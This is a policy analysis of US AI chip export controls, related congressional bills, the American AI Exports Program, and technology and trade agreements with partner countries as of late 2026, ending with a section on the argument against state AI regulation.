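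The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a foreign data centre later takes on a large Chinese customer, it needs authorisation from BIS, and operators who already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters must check who owns the data centre's customers. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, the refusal counts as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before going ahead. Social media companies and online shops can still use rented chips for their recommendation systems without a licence.

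BIS also now requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it sees a higher risk that chips will leak from those countries. Buyers with headquarters or a parent company in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An American cloud company building in Malaysia can therefore get chips more easily than a Malaysian one. The exception keeps the chips under American control and probably also increases America's share of the cloud market in those countries.

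The rule's origins reveal a dispute inside the government. In its announcement, BIS (2026) says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, a strange statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. Quaggin (2026) reports in *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said America's "biggest risk" in AI was China getting ahead. Bessent has also reportedly led criticism inside the cabinet of how Lutnick enforces export controls, though the White House has publicly backed Lutnick.

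The rule's legal basis is open to question. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new legal authority to regulate such services. BIS now says its 2023 rule had prohibited these rentals all along. A company facing penalties could cite the agency's earlier advice in its defense. A statute would settle the matter, which is one reason the bills in Congress still matter now that the rule exists.

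### Three bills in the defence package

By July 2026, members of Congress were trying to add three export control bills to the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027. Beijing called the bills a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). They deal with three ways China can get compute: buying or renting American chips, smuggling them, and making its own.

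The AI OVERWATCH Act, which Mast introduced in December 2025, covers both buying and renting chips. Banks has since taken up the effort in the Senate. The bill would bar sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern, and McCormick-backed provisions would stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in data centres abroad. The Business Times reports that the bill would also treat advanced chip sales more like arms sales, letting Congress block individual licences.

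Accounts differ on how long the ban would last. Lau and colleagues describe a revised version from November as a permanent ban, while Eastland, writing in December about the text in the final negotiations, says it would last at least 18 months. A permanent ban would remain until Congress repealed it, but an 18-month minimum that began at the end of 2026 would expire in mid-2028, when Trump would still be in office and could resume sales.

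A ban at the Blackwell level would also not cover the H200. Trump already says he opposes selling Blackwells to China, so this part of the bill would turn his stated policy into law without reversing the decision that angered Congress. Commerce could keep licensing H200s case by case. To stop that, Congress would need a lower threshold or the power to block licences.

The Chip Security Act, which targets smuggling, would direct Commerce to require a mechanism for tracking the location of advanced chips sent abroad, or for monitoring a customer's inventory of them. In one proposed method, the chip answers a message from a server whose location is known. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and perhaps technically infeasible. That objection became much harder to sustain shortly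 before Huang's public testimony, when Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" customers outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI compute, to adopt software that can locate its processors for government audits. But tracking only reveals that a chip has moved, and somebody still has to act on the information. It also wouldn't prevent a Chinese company from using a chip that stays in Malaysia.

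The MATCH Act, which concerns China's own chip production, would further restrict the machines that companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can sell to Chinese manufacturers. US officials would first have a period to negotiate with allied governments. The administration would then have to impose the controls on foreign companies itself by applying American law outside the United States. An earlier version would have forbidden companies to maintain restricted machines already in China, but the revised text would allow it with American permission.

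Without the MATCH Act or something like it, Huang's objection applies to the other two bills, because they would send customers to Huawei and leave it free to expand. The act would try to keep Huawei short of manufacturing capacity. But allies would bear much of the cost. ASML expects to earn about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue in China, and some partner governments have promised only in general terms to cooperate with American controls.

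The defence bill is a good way to pass other legislation because Congress has passed one every year for over half a century. The House approved its version in July 2026 by only 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Negotiators from the two chambers then had to agree on a common text. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to approve including the three bills, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. Eastland, citing anonymous sources, says the bills had changed very little in the negotiations.

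As of 4 December 2026, none of this was law. The negotiators had not published the final text, and both chambers still had to vote on it before Trump could sign it. A year earlier, the GAIN AI Act was dropped at the same stage, when the White House usually lobbies for its last changes.

Several things favour the bills this time. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump wants more defence spending and money for the Iran war, so he will have to sign almost anything in the package. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace that at least a couple of the measures had up to a 65 percent chance of passing. His estimate may be low, because he gave it around the time of Scott's approval. Republican leaders also have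 a reason to act before January, because Democrats will otherwise write the terms.

Even if the bills passed, they might not be enforced. Enforcement would fall to BIS, which members of both parties say has too few experts and which reports to a president who had agreed to the H200 sales.

### The American AI Exports Program

Meanwhile, the administration is trying to increase sales to everybody else. In July 2025, on the day it published the Action Plan, Trump signed an order telling the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI packages. This led to the American AI Exports Program, which Commerce now calls the American SI Exports Program because the administration has begun to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

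Companies apply as a consortium, led by an "anchor" company that organises the others. A standard consortium must cover five layers of the AI stack: hardware, data systems, models, security and applications for particular industries. Commerce reviews each proposal against national security, foreign policy and the program's requirements. The first round ran from 1 April to 30 June 2026 and attracted 78 applications, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*.

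On 16 November Commerce named 33 consortia led by 19 companies, several of which lead more than one. The leaders include Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks, Snowflake and, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026), Salesforce. A second route opened on 30 November for groups formed around a particular foreign deal. These groups need to supply only the layers the buyer wants.

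The selected groups get faster export licensing, priority access to federal finance and help from American officials in dealing with foreign governments. Commerce also lists their packages in a catalogue and promotes them to foreign buyers, as the Chinese technology site IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* explains. These benefits do not amount to a contract, and there were no public reports of a completed sale under the program by early December 2026.

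*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) had warned in June that the program could end up approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. The list of winners does little to ease that worry, since Microsoft and IBM had been selling technology to foreign governments for decades before Commerce offered to help. The program would have a strategic effect if it persuaded a country to choose American systems over Chinese ones, or made affordable an American offer that would otherwise have been too expensive. The number of consortia does not show whether it has done either.

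Exporting to allies does not contradict a policy of denying chips to China, and Mast has said that he wants more of it. But chips sent to allies are also unavailable to American companies, so anyone who supported the GAIN AI Act because of shortages at home has reason for some doubts about the exports program too. The remote-access rule also partly works against the program, because it makes chips harder to sell in five of the countries where demand has been growing. BIS filed the rule on the same day that Commerce announced the consortia. Priority licensing may make these sales easier for companies in the program, but the quickest way into those markets is now for an American company to build its own data centre there.

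### Evidence on the effects of controls

Few people dispute that the controls have leaked, and Huang has accepted that some chips were diverted. Investigators recently found Nvidia B300 chips, from the Blackwell generation, in a data centre used by the state-owned carrier China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. Khaleej Times cites a Reuters report that a university with close ties to the Chinese military bought H200s in October 2026, despite being on an American export blacklist.

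Opponents of the controls use such cases to argue that a ban does not work. Judging that claim requires comparing the number of chips smuggled in with the number China would buy legally. In a widely cited estimate from June 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number of AI chips smuggled into China during 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a central figure of 140,000. That is about a sixth of what Commerce licensed in a single winter, and about 4 percent of what companies asked for. By these figures, the ban still keeps out most of the chips despite the smuggling, which supports the case for denial. But the range is very wide, and the ban would look considerably less effective if the true number were near the top of it.

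Smuggling estimates also leave out renting, which was probably the easier way to get compute. Nvidia told data-centre operators in November 2026 that at least 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese customers, which would still have let Chinese companies use almost half of a site. Before the new rule, then, the United States tried to keep chips out of China while Chinese companies used them remotely. This weakens any claim that the ban had starved China of compute, and it supports the case for closing the gap. It also partly supports the case for sales, because Chinese developers who rent Nvidia chips keep writing software for them, and Washington can cut off a rented chip much more easily than one in Shanghai.

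The licence applications are better evidence of chip scarcity than politicians' statements. Companies asked for 3.4 million chips, and Alibaba and ByteDance suggested changes to the conditions. They would be unlikely to have done so if Huawei could meet their needs. Some applications may have been speculative or overlapping, so the true demand could be much lower. The same figures also support Huang's claim that Chinese companies would still rather buy American chips if they could.

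Older figures for Chinese production support the same conclusion. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. He was defending controls his own office runs, and Huawei may have expanded production since. If his estimate was even roughly right, Huawei could not have come close to replacing the American chips that Chinese companies wanted a few months later. The Business Times mentions other testimony that the controls have slowed China's progress in AI chips.

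Liang Wenfeng, who founded the AI developer DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips, which supports the case for denial. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, told the *People's Daily* in June 2025 that Huawei's chips were a generation behind American ones, which also supports denial. But he added that Huawei could get good results by combining many of them, as one would expect if Huang were right, though Ren had good reason to sound confident because he had chips to sell.

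Huang's prediction about a protected Huawei is much harder to test, because Washington has restricted both chips and chipmaking machines. The chip restrictions give Huawei more customers, but the machine restrictions make it harder to supply them, so Huawei's output reflects both. Beijing would also have supported Huawei without any American ban. Measuring the ban's effect would require knowing how Huawei would have done if China could freely buy Nvidia's best chips, which it has not been able to do since 2022.

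The H200 decision might have provided some evidence on this, but too few chips reached China. Nvidia's sales there came to $2.4 billion in the three months to October 2026, all from less advanced chips, and the company has told investors to expect no revenue from the country. The H200 policy neither made Chinese developers more dependent on American hardware nor gave the Chinese military several hundred thousand new chips.

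## What partner countries promise in technology and trade agreements

The United States needs help from other governments both to keep chips from China and to sell American AI abroad. Restricted chips can reach China through Malaysia or Singapore if officials there don't stop them, and American companies will struggle to sell the AI stack in a country that taxes their services or demands their code. The Trump administration has therefore asked its partners for promises on both. It signed non-binding Technology Prosperity Deals with the UK, Japan and South Korea in 2025. By August 2026 it had also concluded Agreements on Reciprocal Trade with ten other economies, and these contain firmer promises.

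The administration prefers to deal with each partner separately. Kratsios said in Japan in October 2025 that the United States rejects "global governance of AI innovation" and seeks bilateral agreements instead, according to the American Institute of Physics. This approach favours the United States whatever the subject, because a government negotiating alone with Washington usually has more to lose if talks fail.

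### The Technology Prosperity Deals

Trump and Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, signed the first deal on 18 September 2025. Kratsios signed the Japanese one on 28 October and the Korean one a day later. All three also cover other technologies, including quantum computing and 6G.

The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, the agreement with Britain, says the two governments intend to promote AI exports that "offer the full stack of chips, data centers, and models". The Japanese version, the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025), adds software, applications and "related standards". It also says both governments intend to enforce and strengthen their "protection measures" for sensitive technologies. The exports are supposed to come from both sides, but when Kratsios announced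 the British deal in the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom*, he said that the United States was "exporting its world-class tech stack". He was probably right about the direction of trade, because Britain makes few of the chips and large models that such a stack needs.

The partners also promise to advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks". The British and Japanese texts do not define the phrase, but the Trump administration generally uses such language to mean fewer rules. A British government had already called its approach to AI regulation "pro-innovation" in 2023, so Britain conceded little by signing. South Korea accepted similar wording and still brought a broad AI law into force in January 2026. The Korean deal is more specific about other rules. According to the White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals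 with Japan and Korea*, the two countries will reduce "operational burdens" on technology companies and digital platforms, and remove barriers to new ways of hosting data.

All three deals call for joint work between the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the partner's testing institute. The British and American institutes are to develop best practices in metrology, the science of measurement, exchange staff and improve their understanding of what the most advanced models can do. The Japanese text refers to "advancing and refocusing" the partnership, and one of its stated purposes is to drive AI adoption. In the AI clauses of the British and Japanese texts, the word "safety" appears only in the name of Japan's institute. The Korean plans do include safety standards, according to Digital Watch's *Alliance science pact lifts US–Korea cooperation on AI, quantum, 6G, and space*.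 The wording shows what the administration wants these institutes to emphasise, but it rules out little of their work, because a test of whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack is the same whether its purpose is called safety or security.

Very little in these agreements is binding. The British and American governments wrote that their memorandum is "not intended to constitute or create any legally binding obligations", and that it commits neither side to spend money. Either government can leave by giving notice. The Japanese terms are much the same, and the Korean deal is also non-binding.

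One clause in the British memorandum has still had practical effects. Under it, the memorandum takes effect only "alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, a separate trade framework from May 2025. Washington could therefore delay scientific cooperation with Britain over an unrelated trade dispute without breaking any promise. The Japanese memorandum took effect on signature.

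By December 2025 the United States had suspended talks on its technology deal with Britain. According to Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, the disputes concerned British limits on American farm products, online safety rules and the Digital Services Tax. The tax takes 2 percent of what large search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces earn from British users. It applies only to companies with more than £500 million in worldwide revenue, including more than £25 million from Britain, and most of the companies affected are American. Talks restarted in February 2026, but in late October Kirkwood still described the revival as partial, with the arguments over tax and online safety unresolved.

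American companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside the deal, mostly in AI infrastructure. These were the companies' own plans, and the memorandum does not require anyone to carry them out. OpenAI and others have since abandoned some of them.

The Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release, then reversed the request in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the *Telegraph*. If the report is right, American officials had blocked the better understanding of the most advanced models that both governments said they wanted. Britain could complain but had no legal remedy. The institute's more basic weakness is that most of the models it wants to test belong to American companies, which no memorandum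 could change.

Britain and the United States can still work together outside the stalled deal. In September 2026 they announced a partnership on military AI and autonomous systems between the British defence ministry and the Pentagon's AI office, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026).

The Korean deal has gone more smoothly, though slowly. Korean science minister Bae Kyung-hoon and Kratsios met in New Delhi in February 2026 as the two countries were launching a working group, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Launch of Korea-U.S. Technology Prosperity MOU Implementation Working Group* (2026). The group held its first official session in April. MLex's *South Korea, US launch working group to implement technology-prosperity deal* (2026) says officials used the session to settle how the group would operate and to discuss its goals.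 Six months after signing the deal, the two countries were still working out which projects to pursue.

### The Agreements on Reciprocal Trade

The trade agreements state partners' commitments as obligations, using "shall" where the Technology Prosperity Deals use only "intend". *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), from the technology trade group CCIA, lists ten such agreements, with Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Jordan, Malaysia and Taiwan. CCIA calls them binding, but each enters into force only after both sides have completed their domestic procedures and notified each other.

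The agreements follow a common pattern, but their terms vary with each negotiation. The table compares four of them on the clauses that most directly limit a partner's policies toward digital companies.

| | Taiwan | Malaysia | Indonesia | Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital services taxes | No such taxes, "or similar taxes that discriminate" against US companies | No such taxes that discriminate against US companies | As Malaysia | As Malaysia |
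| Other rules on US digital business | No discrimination against US digital services or products | The same, but Malaysia keeps "the right to regulate in the public interest" | As Taiwan | No discrimination against digital products. A separate clause, with exceptions, covers services |
| Digital agreements with other countries | If Taiwan signs one with China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, the US may end the agreement and restore tariffs | Malaysia must consult the US before signing one that endangers "essential U.S. interests" | Indonesia must "communicate" with the US in the same situation | If consultations fail, the US may end the agreement and restore its April 2025 tariff rate |
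| Response to a broken promise | Each side may act under its own law, after consultations "when practicable" | As Taiwan, with consultations "in good faith" | As Malaysia. Either side may also ask for talks if imports surge or its trade deficit grows | If consultations fail, the US may restore the April 2025 rate on some or all goods |
| Entry into force after final notices | Next day | 60 days | 90 days | 60 days |

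Small differences in wording could matter. Malaysia promises not to impose "digital services taxes, or similar taxes, that discriminate", and the second comma makes it clear that the promise covers only discriminatory taxes. Taiwan's version lacks that comma, so an American official could argue that Taiwan has promised not to impose any digital services taxes.

What counts as discrimination is also unclear, and no case has tested these clauses. *Comparing the Digital Trade Provisions in the New U.S. Trade Deals*, a survey of nine of the agreements, raises the questions of whether a measure must be intended to hurt American companies or merely have that effect, and how far a legitimate regulatory purpose would excuse it. For example, a tax on the largest search engines falls mainly on Google in any country that imposes it.

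Taiwan's other commitments are especially important because TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. They appear in the American Institute in Taiwan's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade Between the United States of America and Taiwan*, which is formally a contract between two unofficial offices because Washington doesn't recognise Taiwan as a state. Taiwan promises "free transfer of data across trusted borders for the conduct of business", but the parties don't define a trusted border. Taiwan could presumably block data transfers to China, but an American company might invoke the clause against a Taiwanese privacy rule.

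Taiwan promises more on export controls than on anything else digital. It must:

- align its rules with American export controls, especially the Foreign Direct Product Rule, through which Washington claims authority over some goods made abroad with American technology;
- stop advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and "advanced computing items" from being diverted to China and the three other countries of concern;
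- extend its controls to intangible technology, which could include chip designs and perhaps AI models;
- phase out technology from countries of concern in its critical digital infrastructure, including cloud systems and data centres;
- make no science and technology agreements with the authorities of those countries, especially on AI, biotechnology and quantum computing.

Taiwanese officials would in effect enforce American policy on companies such as TSMC under Taiwanese law. But it is unclear whether Taiwan must follow only the controls that existed when the agreement was made or every later change as well. If it must follow later changes, the Commerce Department would effectively write part of Taiwan's trade law, and the department has changed course quickly since December 2025.

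The United States promises less in return. Taiwan undertakes not to discriminate against American digital services, while the United States affirms only that it currently has no measures that discriminate against Taiwan in this way. The United States also says that it may take Taiwan's cooperation into account when administering its own export controls, but does not commit to doing so. Malaysia has also agreed to align with American export controls, but in November 2026 BIS still began requiring licences for advanced chips sent there.

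### A worked example: inspecting a model before release

Suppose Taiwan's government proposes a rule that a regulator must inspect every new frontier AI model for dangerous abilities before its developer may offer it in Taiwan. An American developer objects that the inspection would violate the trade agreement.

Article 4.4 bars Taiwan from requiring American companies to hand over, or give access to, "a particular technology", a production process, source code or other "proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business there. The proposed rule seems to set such a condition, since a developer that refuses the inspection can't sell its model.

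The same article makes an exception that lets a regulator or court require a company to make available source code, or "an algorithm expressed in that source code", for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case. The regulator or court must protect the material from unauthorised disclosure. The exception appears to cover a regulator that wants to read the code of one named model and has a secure place to do it.

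AI models fit these terms badly, however. A model's abilities depend mostly on its weights, billions of numbers that are produced by training rather than written by programmers, as source code is. If the weights count as source code, the regulator can use the exception. If they don't, they are probably still "proprietary knowledge", which the article protects without giving regulators any exception, so the ban may cover the most important part of a modern AI system while the exception does not.

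The regulator might not need the weights, because officials could learn a lot by questioning the model and studying its answers. But even that might count as access to "a particular technology", and the exception covers only source code and algorithms. On a strict reading, Taiwan would then have a clearer right to read the developer's code than to question its model. The negotiators can hardly have intended this. They were probably thinking of ordinary software, where the code is the main trade secret.

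A lawyer for the developer could also argue that a "specific" inspection is one that responds to a particular concern, and that a standing rule for every new model is a licensing system. The regulator would answer that it inspects each model separately. If a government institute that only tests and advises did the inspections, the lawyer could dispute whether the institute was a "regulatory body". If the rule covered only models above a certain size, and every such model on the Taiwanese market was American, she could claim discrimination under Article 4.2.

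Taiwan has ways around some of these problems. Article 4.4 protects American companies, defined as those organised under American law, so the regulator could apply the rule to a developer's subsidiary organised under Taiwanese law, although the subsidiary might not have the weights. The regulator could also ask for voluntary access, since the article forbids only requirements. But the article also stops Taiwan from enforcing an "undertaking" to provide access as a condition of doing business, so a developer that had promised access could probably withdraw the promise. Voluntary testing also depends on the US government's goodwill, as the British institute discovered.

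Under the enforcement article, each side judges for itself whether the other has complied and then acts under its own law, with no court or panel to settle disputes. If American officials disliked the inspections, they could raise tariffs even if Taiwan had the better legal argument. Taiwan's regulator would therefore have to consider American trade policy as carefully as the text of Article 4.4. The same inspection in Britain would not break any clause of the Technology Prosperity Deal, but American negotiators could still raise it in the wider trade talks.

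### Tariffs as bargaining power

Partners agreed to these terms mainly because of tariffs. In April 2025 Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to put a 10 percent tariff on all imported goods and higher rates on 60 countries. More than 20 trading partners responded by opening their markets or making deals, according to News India Times' *Trump proposes new tariffs on China, Europe, India and other trade partners* (2026). South Korea accepted a 15 percent tariff on most goods in a deal that included $350 billion of Korean investment, $150 billion of it for shipbuilding, according to the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump's Meeting* (2025). Promises about AI and digital rules were a small part of these deals and cost governments much less than the investment did.

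On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law doesn't allow the president to impose tariffs. This undermined the agreements in two ways. First, partners had made concessions for a discount on tariffs that turned out to be illegal. Taiwan's agreement, for example, sets the American rate for most goods by reference to Trump's April 2025 order. Second, some of the penalties stopped working as written. The agreements with Guatemala and Bangladesh let the United States restore the rate in that same order, but *Comparing the Digital Trade Provisions in the New U.S. Trade Deals* says it presumably can no longer do so.

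The court did not cancel the agreements, and the administration soon found other tariffs. It first imposed 10 percent on all countries under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs for 150 days. In May a trade court held those tariffs unlawful too, in a narrow ruling. The Procurement Lawyer's *IEEPA Tariffs Struck Down, Replacement Tariffs Expired* (2026) explains that an appeals court suspended that ruling and that the tariffs then expired on schedule. The administration now relies on Section 301 of the same act, which covers unfair trade practices. After an investigation into forced labour, it imposed tariffs of 10 to 12.5 percent on 60 countries. On 25 November 2026 it proposed further tariffs on 14 economies that it accuses of producing more than the market needs.

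The new proposal offers lower tariffs to countries that make deals. Singapore would face a tariff of up to 20 percent, but could get 10 percent if it signed a reciprocal trade agreement or otherwise satisfied Washington. India's rate would rise from 17 to 25 percent if it failed to reach a deal, and South Korea's could rise from 15 to 25 percent, according to Business Standard's *US trading partners respond to tariffs with anger, protest and diplomacy*. Many of the proposed rates are close to those partners had negotiated before the ruling. The administration is evidently trying to give the old deals a new legal basis.

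The US government has recovered much of its bargaining power, but it has to work more slowly. Trump could change an emergency tariff overnight, while Section 301 requires an investigation, written comments and usually hearings, and the latest tariffs could not begin before late January 2027. They may also last longer. A Section 301 tariff lasts four years and the government can renew it, so the next president would inherit the latest ones.

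Signing an agreement hasn't exempted any country. Bangladesh, Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia and Taiwan all have reciprocal trade agreements, yet all five are among the 14 targets, as are Japan and South Korea. Under the agreements, the United States kept the right to add tariffs for reasons such as unfair trade or national security. Signing improves a partner's chance of a lower rate but doesn't guarantee one.

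The latest proposal is about factories and does not directly punish countries for regulating AI, but the administration has other ways to do that. It is raising tariffs on Brazil after an investigation that covered the country's digital policies. Kirkwood reports that the administration has also threatened 100 percent tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes.

### Why partners sign, and the case for the deals

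Partner governments had reasons besides tariffs to sign these agreements. Starmer's government had made AI central to its plans for economic growth and hoped that American companies would pay for much of the infrastructure. Japan signed its technology deal on the same day that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi and Trump agreed to secure supplies of critical minerals. The two allies wanted to counter China's growing presence together, according to Jiji Press' *Japan, U.S. to Enhance Cooperation on Rare Earths, AI* (2025). South Korea's government wants the country to be one of the world's top three AI powers, and Ha Jung-woo, the president's AI adviser, called cooperation on research and exports a "springboard" for that aim (Financial News, 2025). Taiwan depends on the United States for weapons, and its agreement includes an American promise to streamline defence trade.

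Supporters of the deals say they improve market access. Technology companies face a growing number of national taxes, data rules and licensing demands, and a common set of promises makes it easier to sell the same service everywhere. CCIA expects the trade agreements to expand access significantly for American digital exporters if governments carry them out, and hopes they will become a template. The App Association, which represents app developers, welcomed similar terms in the wider Korean trade deal because it thinks predictable rules also help small companies. Both groups represent businesses that would benefit, but partner countries can gain too, since a Korean hospital or bank that can use any cloud service has more to choose from.

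Shared standards are a better argument for the Technology Prosperity Deals. If the American, British, Japanese and Korean institutes measured a model's abilities the same way, developers wouldn't have to repeat tests, and officials in Tokyo could trust a result from London. The institutes could also share the few people who know how to do this work. The governments would have to keep letting the institutes cooperate, but they wouldn't need a binding treaty.

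The strategic argument for these deals is that partners can form a bloc. If Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which all supply parts of the chip industry, enforce the same controls, Chinese buyers have fewer alternative suppliers. The three can also offer their combined products to other countries as an alternative to a Chinese system. *Trump Embraces Japan and Korea AI Tech Stacks and Investment Commitments*, by the consultancy BowerGroupAsia, describes joint exports as the administration's core objective in the two Asian deals and says the deals bring Japanese and Korean industrial spending closer to American strategy on China. People who want to deny chips to China and people who want to sell American AI to the world can both support this, which is unusual in the American debate. The approach works only if partners trust Washington to keep supplying them, and repeated tariff threats make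 that trust harder to maintain.

### The case against, and what the texts require

Critics object first that the deals are lopsided. ITPro's *It's a strikingly unequal partnership* makes this argument about the British deal in its title, though it grants that British businesses could benefit. The trade agreements are clearer examples, because their digital clauses place nearly every new duty on the partner country. Supporters could reply that the United States offers lower tariffs in return. That reply is weaker now that the Supreme Court has ruled and the administration has proposed new tariffs on countries that had already signed.

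A second objection is that the deals will weaken partners' rules on technology. Lawyers quoted in Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption* thought the British memorandum could shape how British law develops, and Kirkwood asks whether the British government will trade away powers to regulate digital companies. The pressure to do so comes from the trade talks to which the memorandum is tied. The memorandum itself doesn't require Britain to weaken its rules. It doesn't mention the Digital Services Tax or online safety, and a future government could pass a strict AI law without breaching it.

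So far that pressure has changed less than critics feared. Starmer's government came close to cutting the Digital Services Tax in exchange for lower tariffs but kept it. His successor, Andy Burnham, has offered to discuss the tax, and reports suggest that Britain would replace it only once there was a "global solution". British online safety law also remains in force. The technology deal has stalled as a result, but this may be an acceptable loss for Britain because the deal obliges the United States to provide so little.

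The trade agreements do restrict partners. Taiwan can't single out American companies, and it can't make them hand over technology as a condition of entering its market unless an exception applies. It could still pass a general AI law requiring developers to report accidents or label synthetic images, because the digital section doesn't forbid rules that apply equally to everyone. A government that wanted to inspect models before release would be taking a greater risk.

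These agreements could also make partner countries dependent on the United States. *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025), by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes Britain's choice as "growth, security or sovereignty". Data centres that run American models on American chips would bring growth, but an American government could later use them as leverage, for instance by restricting chip supplies during a dispute. Neither the British nor the Japanese memorandum obliges the country to buy American AI. Taiwan needn't buy it either, but it has fewer options because it has promised to remove Chinese technology from its cloud services and data centres, which rules out one of the two largest suppliers. Many Taiwanese would want that anyway for their own security.

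The hardest effect to observe would be a government deciding not to write a rule. A Malaysian official considering safety tests for AI models knows that the United States can treat them as a trade barrier and that no independent body will settle the dispute. The official may drop the idea long before anyone in the US government hears of it. Malaysia's right to regulate in the public interest might offer some reassurance, but it comes from a footnote to the clause on discrimination, and its legal force is doubtful.

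## The case that regulation would lose the race

American lawmakers hear that regulating AI could cost the country its lead over China. On 13 September 2026, the day after the head of Anthropic called on AI companies to slow down, House speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China", according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Trump wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

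Other Republicans had made the case more generally. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article that attacks this line of reasoning, quotes him. Brian Babin, who chairs the House Science Committee, writes in *Trump sees the China threat* (2026) that the race "hinges on smart policy, not government control". AI companies use the argument too. In submissions to the White House in March 2025, OpenAI warned that a patchwork of state rules could undermine American leadership, and Google asked for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models.

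The argument has five premises:

1. Rules slow developers down enough to matter.
2. Separate regimes in up to fifty states multiply the cost.
3. China's government does not slow its own developers as much.
4. The lost time would change who leads, and the lead would last long enough to be worth having.
5. Coming second would endanger the country more than the rules would protect it.

Politicians usually state the first three premises and assume the other two, although the argument fails without them. Which policy follows also depends on which premise the argument mainly relies on. If rules of any kind slow developers too much, federal rules are as bad as state ones. But if the problem is fifty different regimes, one strict national law would solve it, and someone could want that law without caring about China.

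### From a moratorium to a federal bill

The most direct way to act on the argument is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of Trump's tax and spending bill, after supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Only Republican Thom Tillis voted to keep it, so Cruz and all six sponsors of S.Res. 490 voted to remove it.

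These senators still wanted to beat China. The moratorium would have stopped states from regulating AI and put no federal rules in place of state ones. The consumer group Public Citizen credited its defeat to an alliance that included social conservatives and child safety groups, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). Trump asked for another ban in November 2025, either in the defence bill or in a separate one, and again failed to get it.

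He then tried to act without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has repeatedly argued, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). To block a state law, the task force has to persuade a court that it conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law.

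Pressure on states can work without a court ruling, though. Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had decided the suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia proposed a bill to make large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia then took 69.5 percent of the vote in a Republican primary against a sitting state senator.

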